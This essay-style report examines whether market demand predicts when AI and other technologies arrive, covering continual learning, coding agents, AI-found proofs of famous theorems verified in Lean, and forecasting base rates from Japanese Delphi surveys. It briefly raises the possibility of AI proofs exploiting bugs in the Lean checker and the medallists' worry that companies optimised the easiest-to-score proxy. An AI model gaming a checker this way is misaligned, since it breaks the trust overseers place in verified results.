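GPT-6.2 Astra's success at playing a toy piano with a simulated humanoid supports Mowshowitz, because the model relied only on notes and code from its practice attempts, much like Patel's saxophone students. But playing a toy piano only requires hitting the right keys at the right times, whereas a saxophonist has to learn a feel for breath and lips. The notes were not enough for any model to do laundry, where touch matters more.

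Companies are also selling products that they say improve with use, roughly as Patel predicted for 2026. Microsoft updated its tools for the "continuous improvement" of AI agents in November, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026). *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (Founder Park, 2026) reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and a co-founder of OpenAI are betting on continual learning, and that a Chinese team, Mind Lab, is doing the same. Mind Lab wants to make training a model as simple as using one. That would provide the easy retraining that Greenblatt said was missing, but somebody would still have to notice that the model needed retraining and choose what to train it on.

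Neither announcement includes a test of what Patel asked for, a model that after six months understands a job as well as a person who has done it for six months. His dates of 2028 and 2032 are still ahead, so his disagreement with Mowshowitz is unsettled. So far, demand has led to steadily better workarounds for the lack of learning on the job, and to a growing number of attempts to provide it.

### How workarounds change demand

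A good workaround reduces what buyers would pay for the full solution. In the legal memo example, perfect citations were worth two hours of a lawyer's time, or $600. If the model instead links each citation to its source, so that checking it takes one minute instead of four, the lawyer spends only half an hour checking. Perfect citations are then worth $150, even though the model invents as many citations as before.

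If research responded to this smaller prize as drug research responds to market size, cutting the prize by three quarters would slow the rate of invention by 27 percent at the elasticity of 0.23 that Dubois and colleagues estimated, and by 75 percent at an elasticity of 1. AI research may respond differently from drug research. Still, Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that developers were not trying more ambitious forms of learning in their products because easier improvements were available elsewhere, which is what we would expect to see if the incentive were weaker.

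Workarounds also help, because they bring in revenue and show developers where models fail. If Patel is right that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for a true substitute for a knowledge worker, notes and long contexts could deliver half of that value and still leave developers with an enormous incentive. Demand will probably weaken most for factual reliability, where a link and a quick check already satisfy many customers. Demand for learning on the job should last longer, because a biologist whose slides keep changing cannot get the same result by writing longer instructions.

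## Software and mathematics

Language models cannot yet learn a job over six months as an employee does, but they can write most of a company's code, and in 2026 they began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, who typically earn around $130,000, so employers pay them roughly $220 billion a year. Hardly anyone buys theorems. The National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American mathematics research, has typically spent about $250 million a year on it, or around a nine-hundredth as much. Models began proving these theorems only a year or so after they could write most of a company's code, a much shorter gap than we would expect if market size set the pace.

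### From single lines to whole tasks

In 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. By 2026 a coding agent could take an instruction, edit many files, run the program and fix its own mistakes.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model fails more often than it succeeds. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time they take skilled people. The estimates cover most of this period and rose from about half a minute for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is about nine doublings in under four years.

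METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and a model that fails half the time may not save effort. In another METR experiment, from early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI tools.

Anthropic's figures for its own code show actual use. Claude wrote under 10 percent of the code the company merged into its products in February 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September. Anthropic did not define a contribution, so some of the rise since May may come from a different way of counting. It also did not say how much of the code people had to change before release.

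Each engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The human-written share could therefore have fallen to about 2 percent (1/45) without any engineer writing less than before. This increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in useful software, since a model may write a long program where a person would have written a short one.

According to the prospectus, engineers at Anthropic increasingly "direct and review" the work. In September the company announced that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development on models, always under supervision, and did large parts of most of the rest "under close human direction" (Huamani, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026). So AI coding is widely used, but people still set the goals and check the results.

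### Three proofs from the autumn of 2026

Mathematics changed even faster. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had only found existing solutions and that the executive deleted the post.

Eleven months later, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations allow a smoothly flowing fluid to reach infinite speed at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. Its version allows an outside force on the fluid, but the force must be smooth, with no jumps or kinks.

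Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed much of the method. They added together infinitely many layers of flow, each harmless by itself, until the total became infinite at one point. Their construction needed a force that was not smooth, whereas OpenAI's proof gets the same kind of blowup with a smooth force.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how OpenAI found the proof. About 100 AI agents first spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Then about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. Another model took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

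According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI had started on 1 September after hearing rumours of a rival result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using the Madrid method on the Euler equations, and Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

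On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, distinguishing puzzles where almost all the rules can be satisfied from those where hardly any can is as hard as a large class of famously difficult problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to release a milestone result of their own when they heard OpenAI's proof was coming.

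This proof also has a Lean certificate, but no human seemed to have understood it when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about it the next day. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She called the central construction "alien craziness" and said that nobody could read the paper without an AI's help.

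On 20 November Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how closely the prime numbers follow a simple statistical pattern. The Lean version of the proof has 17.4 million lines, which would take 201 days to read at one line a second without stopping.

Mathematicians can rely on an AI proof with a Lean certificate before they understand it because Lean has a good record so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been withdrawn. Lean has had bugs that let people "prove" that 0 = 1. Aaronson saw no sign that the AI proofs were exploiting any weaknesses, but he wants Lean's developers to fix the remaining ones urgently.

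A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. If someone had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean would have accepted a proof of an easier theorem that did not answer the prize question.

### How automatic checking trains a model

A computer can often check whether a program or a mathematical answer is right, and developers use these checks to train models on enormous numbers of attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a common version of this method in 2024. To see how it works, suppose the task is to write a program that finds the median, or middle value, of a list.

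1. The developers write tests. The median of 3, 1, 2 must come out as 2, and the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 as 2.5.
2. The model writes eight programs for the same request, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. A computer runs the tests. Six programs sort the list and pick a single number from the middle, so they fail on the list of four. Two average the middle pair and pass.
4. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, for an average of 0.25. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing programs more likely, with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the failing ones less likely, with a strength of 0.25.
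5. The process repeats with another task.

Nobody has to explain to the model why the median of an even-length list is the average of its two middle values. If each test takes a minute, 1,000 computers can check 1.44 million attempts a day. By contrast, a phase 3 trial takes years to test one Alzheimer's drug, and when a robot drops a towel, someone has to put it back before the next attempt.

The loop stops working when a task is too hard, because if all eight programs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds only about 8 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). Developers therefore need tasks that the model already solves occasionally, and harder ones for when it improves. Mathematics has plenty of both. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level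 Math*, OpenAI's Noam Brown recalls that developers were still using primary school problems as a standard test in 2024, before models quickly progressed through a series of harder tests up to olympiad level.

Google DeepMind used Lean in this kind of loop for AlphaProof, which practised on millions of formal statements and solved three hard competition problems in 2024. The company took more than a year to publish its methods in a journal, and the mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American that such secrecy was common because "there is now a lot of commercial interest". OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about how they trained the models behind the autumn proofs, so the role of automatic checking in that training is partly inferred.

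Checking proofs also became easier during 2026. In February OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems and warned, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". By September a model could translate a major proof into Lean in less than a day. For Navier–Stokes, the agents had already found the proof before it was translated, so Lean seems to have confirmed the result without guiding the search.

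### What the checks leave out

In both fields, the models are worse at the parts of the work that no program can check. A test can show that code gives the right output, but it is little help in judging whether other programmers can maintain the code or whether the customer asked for the right thing. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether anyone can follow it. Buckmaster called the first AI proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

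This contrast is better evidence for the importance of checking than the speed of progress in either field alone. The same models, with the same funding, produced correct proofs and bad explanations of them, so a shortage of money or general ability cannot easily explain the difference. Haste could explain some of it, since both teams were hurrying to publish. The gap may also close quickly. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the Unique Games proof achieved, it put together a reasonable answer from claims scattered across the paper.

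Whether AI has delivered the mathematics people wanted depends on whether they wanted solved problems or understanding. In the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can solve major open problems. But they regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that many rushed solutions will damage the process by which mathematicians turn a proof into ideas that students can learn. On their view, AI companies have supplied the part of mathematics that was easiest to score. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury", and that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully understood, so on his view the capability has arrived.

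### Did investors want the theorems?

There was some economic demand for mathematics. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at several million dollars, and the company said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The prize is $1 million and the result has no immediate practical use, so OpenAI must have had another reason to spend the money. An obvious possibility is that famous problems impress investors.

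There is some evidence from mathematics that strong economic demand predicts the arrival of a hard AI capability. On its podcast, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital introduced OpenAI's olympiad team by calling their gold medal "one of the most important milestones" on the way to superintelligence. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* says the AI industry is spending extraordinary sums on the idea that mechanical theorem-proving is the key to more general reasoning. Rivalry between AI companies also matters. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own later the same day.

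The medallists object to companies using mathematical problems "as a benchmark", but they never mention investors. Companies also need hard tests for their own purposes. OpenAI disproved one of Erdős's conjectures while evaluating an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The statement shows even less demand from users. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed it, and mathematicians are the people most likely to use an AI that proves theorems. The signatories were objecting to how companies used the technology, though, and the statement says AI could help mathematics.

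So investors probably did provide a good part of the demand for AI that can prove theorems. But this demand does little to explain why theorems came before other things that investors would like. A robot that unloaded the washing machine and folded the laundry would impress them at least as much, and a drug that stopped Alzheimer's would impress them more. A commenter on Aaronson's blog asked for cures for diseases and a fusion reactor instead, since the Riemann hypothesis "ain't going to pay the bills". Companies had good reason to show off their models with theorems because the models were becoming good at proving them and Lean could settle disputes about whether a proof was correct.

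Once a general model is good enough, a hard capability needs very little demand of its own to arrive. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI estimated the computing to find the ten results it announced in August would cost about $2,000 at its normal prices, or about $200 per result. That excludes the cost of building the model, which companies paid for largely because they expected to sell it for coding and other work. Mathematics was partly a by-product of that market, as translation was.

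### Other explanations for the speed

Software and mathematics are closer to one case than two, because the same models do both. They also share advantages besides automatic checking. Models can learn from huge amounts of published code and mathematics, and neither kind of work requires handling physical objects. The people who build AI are also programmers, so they can use a better coding tool as soon as it works and immediately see where it fails.

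The game of Go helps to separate the effect of being able to check results from the effect of having many human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player without studying human games. It played millions of games against itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won. There was also almost no market for a Go program, although DeepMind's owner, Google, gained publicity from it.

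Strong demand and easily checked answers do not guarantee that a problem will be solved. Much of the world's encryption has relied on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Anyone can check an answer with one multiplication, and spies and criminals would pay a fortune for a fast way to find one. In 2001 RSA Security offered $200,000 for the factors of a 617-digit number, and nobody had claimed the money when it ended the contest in 2007. More guesses help little, because almost all of them fail and a failed guess gives hardly any information about how to make a better one.

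## How often wanted technologies arrive

RSA Security's unclaimed prize shows that offering money for an answer does not always produce one, but a single case cannot show how often such offers fail. Few large sets of scored cases exist, and the people who scored them used very different standards.

### Prizes for unsolved problems

Companies often offer prizes for much smaller problems than factoring a 617-digit number, and most of the prizes in the best-known study went unclaimed too. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani, 2010) covers 166 scientific problems that companies posted on InnoCentive, a website where outsiders compete to solve them for cash. Outsiders solved 49, or 30 percent.

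This tests demand unusually directly, because each company had described what it wanted and promised to pay for it. The problems were probably harder than average, since the companies' own laboratories had usually failed to solve them. But each also had to be small enough for an outsider to solve within months, and most prizes were tens of thousands of dollars. A winning entry demonstrated a method to the company's satisfaction but was not yet a product.

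People were more likely to win when their expertise was further from the problem's field. Similarly, the first general advance in machine translation came from people who had worked on speech recognition. A buyer who funds only a field's specialists may never reach the person who can solve the problem.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts about future technology about every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) explains the Delphi method that the surveys use. The organisers list topics, each a short description of an advance, such as a solar cell that turns more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. Experts say how important each topic is and when they expect it to happen. The organisers then show everyone the overall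 results and ask again, and some people move towards the majority view. The median date in the second round becomes the forecast.

The agreement this produces adds little evidence, because the experts learn only what the others think between rounds. Repeating the survey also changes the dates only slightly. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of the tenth survey moved the expected date back by two or three years for about 20 percent of topics.

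In 2009 panels of specialists judged whether each topic in the first five surveys had arrived in full, in part or not at all. *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), by NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, reports that of 4,052 topics, 864 had arrived in full (21 percent), 1,984 in part (49 percent) and 1,204 not at all (30 percent). People who cite this work usually quote the combined figure of 70 percent, most of which is topics that had arrived only in part.

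Earlier panels assessed the first four surveys 17 or 18 years after each one. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, collects those assessments. The table compares them with the position at the end of 2009.

| Survey | In full after 17–18 years | At least in part after 17–18 years | In full by end of 2009 | At least in part by end of 2009 |
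|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 64% | 35% | 72% |
| 1977 | 21% | 84% | 29% | 69% |
| 1982 | 20% | 71% | 25% | 74% |
| 1987 | 16% | 71% | 17% | 69% |
| 1992 | 10% | 68% | 10% | 69% |

A forecaster estimating whether a capability will arrive within about twenty years could therefore start from a probability of 70 percent or 20 percent, depending on what counts as arrival.

### What counted as partial success

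The panels could give a topic partial credit if some of it had happened, if it combined several advances and one had arrived, or if its wording was loose enough to support either verdict. Under these rules, the topics from the 1992 survey that they judged to have partly arrived by 2009 included AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, space tourism around the Earth, and practical gene therapy for many inherited diseases. Gene therapy got partial credit even though European regulators did not approve their first one until 2012.

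The figures for the 1977 survey show how unreliable this category is. In 1994 assessors found that 84 percent of the survey's topics had arrived at least in part, but by 2009 the figure had fallen to 69 percent. Technologies rarely disappear once they have arrived, so the later panels were probably stricter or counted differently. The figures for full arrival are more plausible, since they rise or stay level in every row.

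Full arrival fell from 28 percent for the 1971 survey to 10 percent for the 1992 survey, but technology did not necessarily slow down. 未来工学研究所 points out that the later surveys had more topics about explaining something or bringing it into wide use. Wide use is hard to judge, so assessors often gave those topics partial credit. The organisers also moved away from easy topics. Topics that experts expected relatively soon fell from 24 percent of the 1971 list to 2 percent of the 1992 list.

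How accurate the experts' dates look depends on whether partial successes count. NISTEP's counts imply that in 1992 the experts expected 922 topics to arrive by the end of 2009. If their median dates were well calibrated, at least half of those topics should have arrived by then. In fact, 67 percent had arrived at least partly, but only about 10 percent had arrived fully.

### Which topics did not arrive

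Arrival rates rose less with time than we might expect. Over the 15 to 20 years after their first assessments, full arrival rose by only seven or eight percentage points for the 1971 and 1977 surveys. The share of topics that had not arrived at all was 28 percent for the 1971 survey after 38 years and 31 percent for the 1992 survey after 17. Yokoo concludes that the topics that had not arrived either cannot be achieved within a few decades or have become pointless. These two shares come from different lists of topics, so comparing them is weaker evidence than following one list with the same judges, but they do not support the idea that nearly everything on such a list eventually arrives.

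The date experts expected was a better guide to whether a technology arrived. In the first three surveys, more than 80 percent of the topics expected within 15 years had arrived at least in part by 2009. The share was about 70 percent for topics expected in 16 to 20 years, about half for 21 to 25 years, and at least 30 percent for 25 to 30 years. Experts' dates therefore contain information about how hard a problem is, which Acemoglu and Linn's measure of market size leaves out.

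Expert ratings of importance are the closest proxy for demand in these data. In all five surveys, topics rated as more important tended to arrive more often, which NISTEP attributes to the priority they received. But the gap in ratings was small. According to 未来工学研究所, topics that arrived in full averaged 65.5 on an importance index that runs to 100, those that arrived in part averaged 67.2, and those that did not arrive averaged 61.6. Experts may also rate a topic as important partly because they think it is feasible, which would explain some of the gap.

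The panels also recorded why topics had failed, and technical difficulty was the most common reason overall. In medicine and health care it accounted for more than three quarters of the failures. Cost mattered more in energy, transport and space. Yokoo gives 13 examples from the most important topics of the 1992 survey that experts had expected by 2009 and that had not arrived. Technical difficulty was a reason for eight of them:

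- an HIV vaccine, expected in 2003
- large solar cells made of amorphous silicon with an efficiency above 20 percent, expected in 2004
- treatments that stop cancer from spreading, expected in 2007 after earlier surveys had given earlier dates
- wide industrial use of materials that superconduct at room temperature, expected in 2008
- checking methods that let programmers write large software quickly and without errors, expected in 2009
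- higher cancer survival, faster data storage and a new method of long-distance optical communication.

An HIV vaccine was clearly wanted and did not arrive. Some of the other failures matter less to buyers than the count suggests, because another technology did the same job. Experts in 1992 expected nearly every country to join an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004. The internet made that unnecessary. Amorphous silicon never reached 20 percent efficiency in large solar panels, but ordinary crystalline silicon did, and buyers got cheap solar power. Forecasts that specify what a technology should do, but not how, should therefore succeed somewhat more often than these surveys imply.

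### How the list itself affects the rate

NISTEP counted topics that had arrived ahead of schedule but left out those that had not arrived if their expected date was 2010 or later. This raises the success rate, though not by much overall. If all 268 topics missing from the count had failed, the share that arrived at least in part would fall from 70 to 66 percent, and from 69 to 60 percent for the 1992 survey alone.

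The way panels choose topics creates a more serious bias. For the ninth survey, NISTEP asked panels for topics that were important and, in most cases, achievable by 2040. If earlier panels chose topics in a similar way, the lists leave out most of what people wanted but experts considered hopeless. The 70 percent would then be a success rate for things specialists already thought achievable within about thirty years, not for everything with a large market.

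The lists also leave out things that experts have stopped thinking about or not yet considered. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025) found 14 topics that mention AI in the 1992 survey, none in the 2010 survey and 44 in the 2025 survey. Two years after the 2010 survey, a neural network's victory in an image recognition contest set off the deep learning boom. Some topics in 2010 may have described AI without using the word, but the pattern suggests that panels choose fashionable topics.

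Experts were also sometimes too pessimistic. Of the 227 topics that experts in the 1992 survey expected in 2010 or later, 73 had arrived at least in part by the end of 2009, although only five, including the sequencing of the human genome, had arrived in full. The 73 included 29 of the 46 topics in the life sciences, but only two of 20 in energy and one of 19 in space. A median forecast also obscures the views of the few people who know that a breakthrough is close. Yokoo notes that experts answering the sixth survey, just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015.

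未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70 percent had arrived at least in part. The result is a little more impressive than it looks, because the list included 147 topics from the fifth survey that the 2009 panels had marked as failures. Assessors also labelled successes as led by needs or by science where they could tell. That split would directly test demand pull, but the published summary gives only the combined rate.

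### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

The best-known American list has a lower success rate. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel score these forecasts, and the panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely.

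Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

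Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser reasons that the forecasts on the first list must therefore have had probabilities above 83 percent, which would make a success rate of 45 percent a sign of severe overconfidence. He is cautious about this conclusion because many of the forecasts were vague, the book says that it does not try to predict particular aspects of the future, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same list.

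About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Albright asks whether Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, made computing easier to predict. This seems plausible, because engineers could see that processing and storage would keep getting cheaper, and many of the wanted products needed little else.

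The Japanese surveys show a similar advantage, but only in some parts of computing. In the 1982 survey, 51 percent of topics in communications, information and electronics had fully arrived by 2009, twice the rate for the whole survey. In the 1992 survey, communications again did best, with 34 percent of its topics fully arrived. But information and electronics, now a separate field, was among the worst when partial successes were included. Cheap chips were enough to carry phone calls around the world, but not to produce large programs without errors. A capability that runs on computers should get the higher base rate only if more computing power would plausibly deliver it.

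### Davidson's rule for ambitious goals

Most of the items on these lists are much less ambitious than the goals that have occupied a whole research field for decades. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a rule for estimating the chance that a field will reach such a long-sought goal. The rule uses little more than the number of years people have tried and failed.

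Suppose that before work began, we would have given the field a 1 in *X* chance of success in its first year. The rule treats this as if we had seen one success in *X* imaginary years of trying. Each real year of failure adds a year without adding a success, so after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(*X* + *n*).

To find the chance over several years, we multiply the chances of failing in each:

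(*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*) × (*X* + *n*)/(*X* + *n* + 1) × ...

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. Over *m* years, the chance of failing every time is (*X* − 1 + *n*)/(*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*), so the chance of success is

*m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Davidson used the rule for AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Researchers founded the field in 1956, so by 2020 they had worked for 64 years without reaching that goal. If *X* is 100, the chance of success in the following 16 years is

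16 / (99 + 64 + 16) = 16/179 ≈ 9 percent

The estimate depends more on the choice of *X* than on the 64 years of failure. Removing those years would raise the chance over 16 years to 14 percent. Changing *X* to Davidson's preferred value of 300 lowers it to 4 percent, and his most cautious value, 1,000, lowers it to 1.5 percent. Lindy's Law, which Scott Alexander used to estimate when AI might get its next big advance, is the same formula with *X* set to 1. It would give 20 percent here, but it in effect assumes that success in the first year was certain.

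The formula has no separate term for demand. Davidson also tried counting research effort or computing power instead of years. This gives a higher chance when a field is growing quickly, because each year then contains more attempts. But a forecaster who does this assumes that extra effort steadily brings success closer, which is what anyone predicting success from demand needs to show.

Ideally, we would choose *X* using a list of research fields with ambitious goals and a count of how many reached them. Davidson admits he lacks systematic data on the fields that failed. The examples that come to mind suffer from survivorship bias, so his values of *X* rest largely on judgement.

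The Japanese surveys allow a rough check of the rule's shape, because the rule also predicts what share of a group of similar goals should arrive over time. In the 1971 survey, 28 percent of the goals had been fully achieved after 18 years, which implies an *X* of about 47. With that *X*, the rule predicts 45 percent after 38 years, but only 35 percent had arrived. Its predictions for the next three surveys are also too high, by three to five percentage points. The comparison is loose because different panels made the two assessments, but the rule overestimates the share in all four surveys.

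One likely reason is that the rule makes success certain if people keep trying for long enough, whereas some goals may be impossible or not worth pursuing. Suppose we had initially thought there was a 30 percent chance that the goal would never be reached. With *X* at 100, 64 years of failure would raise that to about 41 percent, and the chance of success in the next 16 years would be about 5 percent instead of the 9 percent the rule gives.

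### Base rates by level of arrival

The wording of the Japanese topics roughly matches the three levels of arrival. In the 1992 survey, 27 percent of topics were about developing something, which is close to a demonstration. Another 40 percent were about practical use, or a working product, and 27 percent were about wide use. The remaining 6 percent were about explaining something. The success rates combine all four groups, so the rate of full arrival mostly describes products and wide use. That rate is probably too high for wide use alone, because assessors often gave wide-use topics only partial credit.

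The contest problems are the only items in the table chosen because buyers would pay heavily for them. Low need explains some of the failures in the Japanese data, so a forecaster can reasonably use a somewhat higher rate for a capability with strong demand. The increase should be modest, because technical difficulty explains more of the failures.

| Level of arrival | Time allowed | Share or chance | Source | Main biases |
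|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration that satisfies the buyer | Months | 30% | Jeppesen and Lakhani | Companies had already failed to solve the problems, but the problems and prizes were small |
| Part of what people wanted, at any level | 17–18 years | 64–84% | 未来工学研究所 | Generous partial credit; experts mostly chose topics they thought achievable |
| Part of what people wanted, where experts expected a wait of 25–30 years | 27–38 years | At least 30% | NISTEP | The same |
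| All of what people wanted, mostly a product or wide use | 17–18 years | 10–28% | 未来工学研究所 | Precise wording can count a success by another method as a failure; later lists had fewer easy topics |
| All of what people wanted, mostly a product or wide use | 22–38 years | 17–35% | NISTEP | The same; the count omits some late-dated topics that had not arrived |
| Innovation in use, all fields | 33 years | About 45% | Albright | Vague forecasts, one pair of forecasters and eight judges |
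| Innovation in use, computing and communications | 33 years | About 80% | Albright | The same; many forecasts needed only cheaper hardware |
| Central goal of a research field | 16 years, after 64 without success | 1.5–9% | Davidson | A formula, not a count; assumes the goal is achievable and lacks data on failed fields |

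## Signs that money will not be enough

A base rate gives every capability in a group the same chance of arriving. Between 10 and 28 percent of the topics on the Japanese surveys had fully arrived after 17 or 18 years, but a forecaster can't use that range to work out which topics will arrive. Warning signs might help with that, meaning facts that people could observe before the outcome and that made failure or long delay more likely.

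### The seven cases compared

Each delay in the table starts from a prominent early forecast or target. "So far" means the capability still falls short of what that forecast described.

| Case | Demand | Committed money | Technical barrier | Outcome by late 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | US agencies wanted Russian science in English | About $20 million by the mid-1960s | Choosing between meanings takes knowledge of the world | Wide use | 47 years |
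| Driverless cars | $300–400 billion of revenue forecast for 2035 | Perhaps $100 billion, including chips and driver-assistance parts | Rare situations | Taxis in 15 metropolitan areas | 4 years so far |
| Laundry robots | $250 billion a year of Americans' time | $60 million for Laundroid, $1 billion for Physical Intelligence | Cloth has no fixed shape, and few recordings exist to learn from | Demonstrations, and a product that needs remote helpers | 33 years so far |
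| Alzheimer's drugs | Dementia costs the US $409 billion a year | $42.5 billion on trials, 1995–2021 | Disputed cause, slow trials | Two drugs that modestly slow decline | 1 year so far |
| Fuel from wood and straw | A legal target of 16 billion gallons for 2022 | About $700 million for three plants | Raw material that jams, costly enzymes | No sustained US production from straw | 14 years so far |
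| Reliable facts and learning on the job | Perhaps trillions of dollars a year for a full substitute for a knowledge worker | No separate figure | Facts without a pattern; new training erases old skills | Fewer invented facts, workarounds for learning | None yet |
| Software and mathematics | $220 billion a year of programmers' pay, very little for theorems | No separate figure | Long tasks that one wrong step can spoil | Coding agents in wide use, major theorems proved | None |

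Market size does not explain why coding agents are in wide use while laundry robots still need remote helpers and no drug stops Alzheimer's. The yearly figures for programming, laundry and dementia are all between $220 billion and $409 billion, although they were calculated in different ways.

The amount of money committed does not explain the outcomes either. Alzheimer's trials cost about two thousand times as much as the early research on machine translation. But forecasters need to know how much people spent, because a capability still missing after $40 billion of work is probably harder to achieve than one that hardly anybody funded.

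### Fusion power: decades of need without the money

Fusion power illustrates this difference. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and a working reactor would have almost unlimited fuel. The fuel has to be hotter than 50 million degrees. Most researchers try to hold it in place with magnets, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak.

In its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the US Energy Research and Development Administration described five levels of funding for developing a demonstration fusion power plant. It warned that at the lowest level a practical system "might never be built". The "aggressive" middle level would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars (roughly $75 billion today) and produce a demonstration plant in 1998. At the highest level, the plant would open around 1990.

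The government never paid for the aggressive plan. The table compares the plan's yearly costs with the actual budgets in *Data for Figures*, from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Both are in 1978 dollars, converted with that office's price indexes.

| Year | Aggressive plan | Actual budget | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $332 million | 81% |
| 1982 | $755 million | $297 million | 39% |
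| 1986 | $794 million | $181 million | 23% |

In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion fusion effort, but the government never carried it out, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004). The energy crisis was ending, and President Reagan's administration cut energy research. In the mid-1990s Congress cut fusion again, from $365 million to $225 million in two years, and told the Department of Energy to stop working to a schedule. Officials then moved fusion from the energy budget to the science budget.

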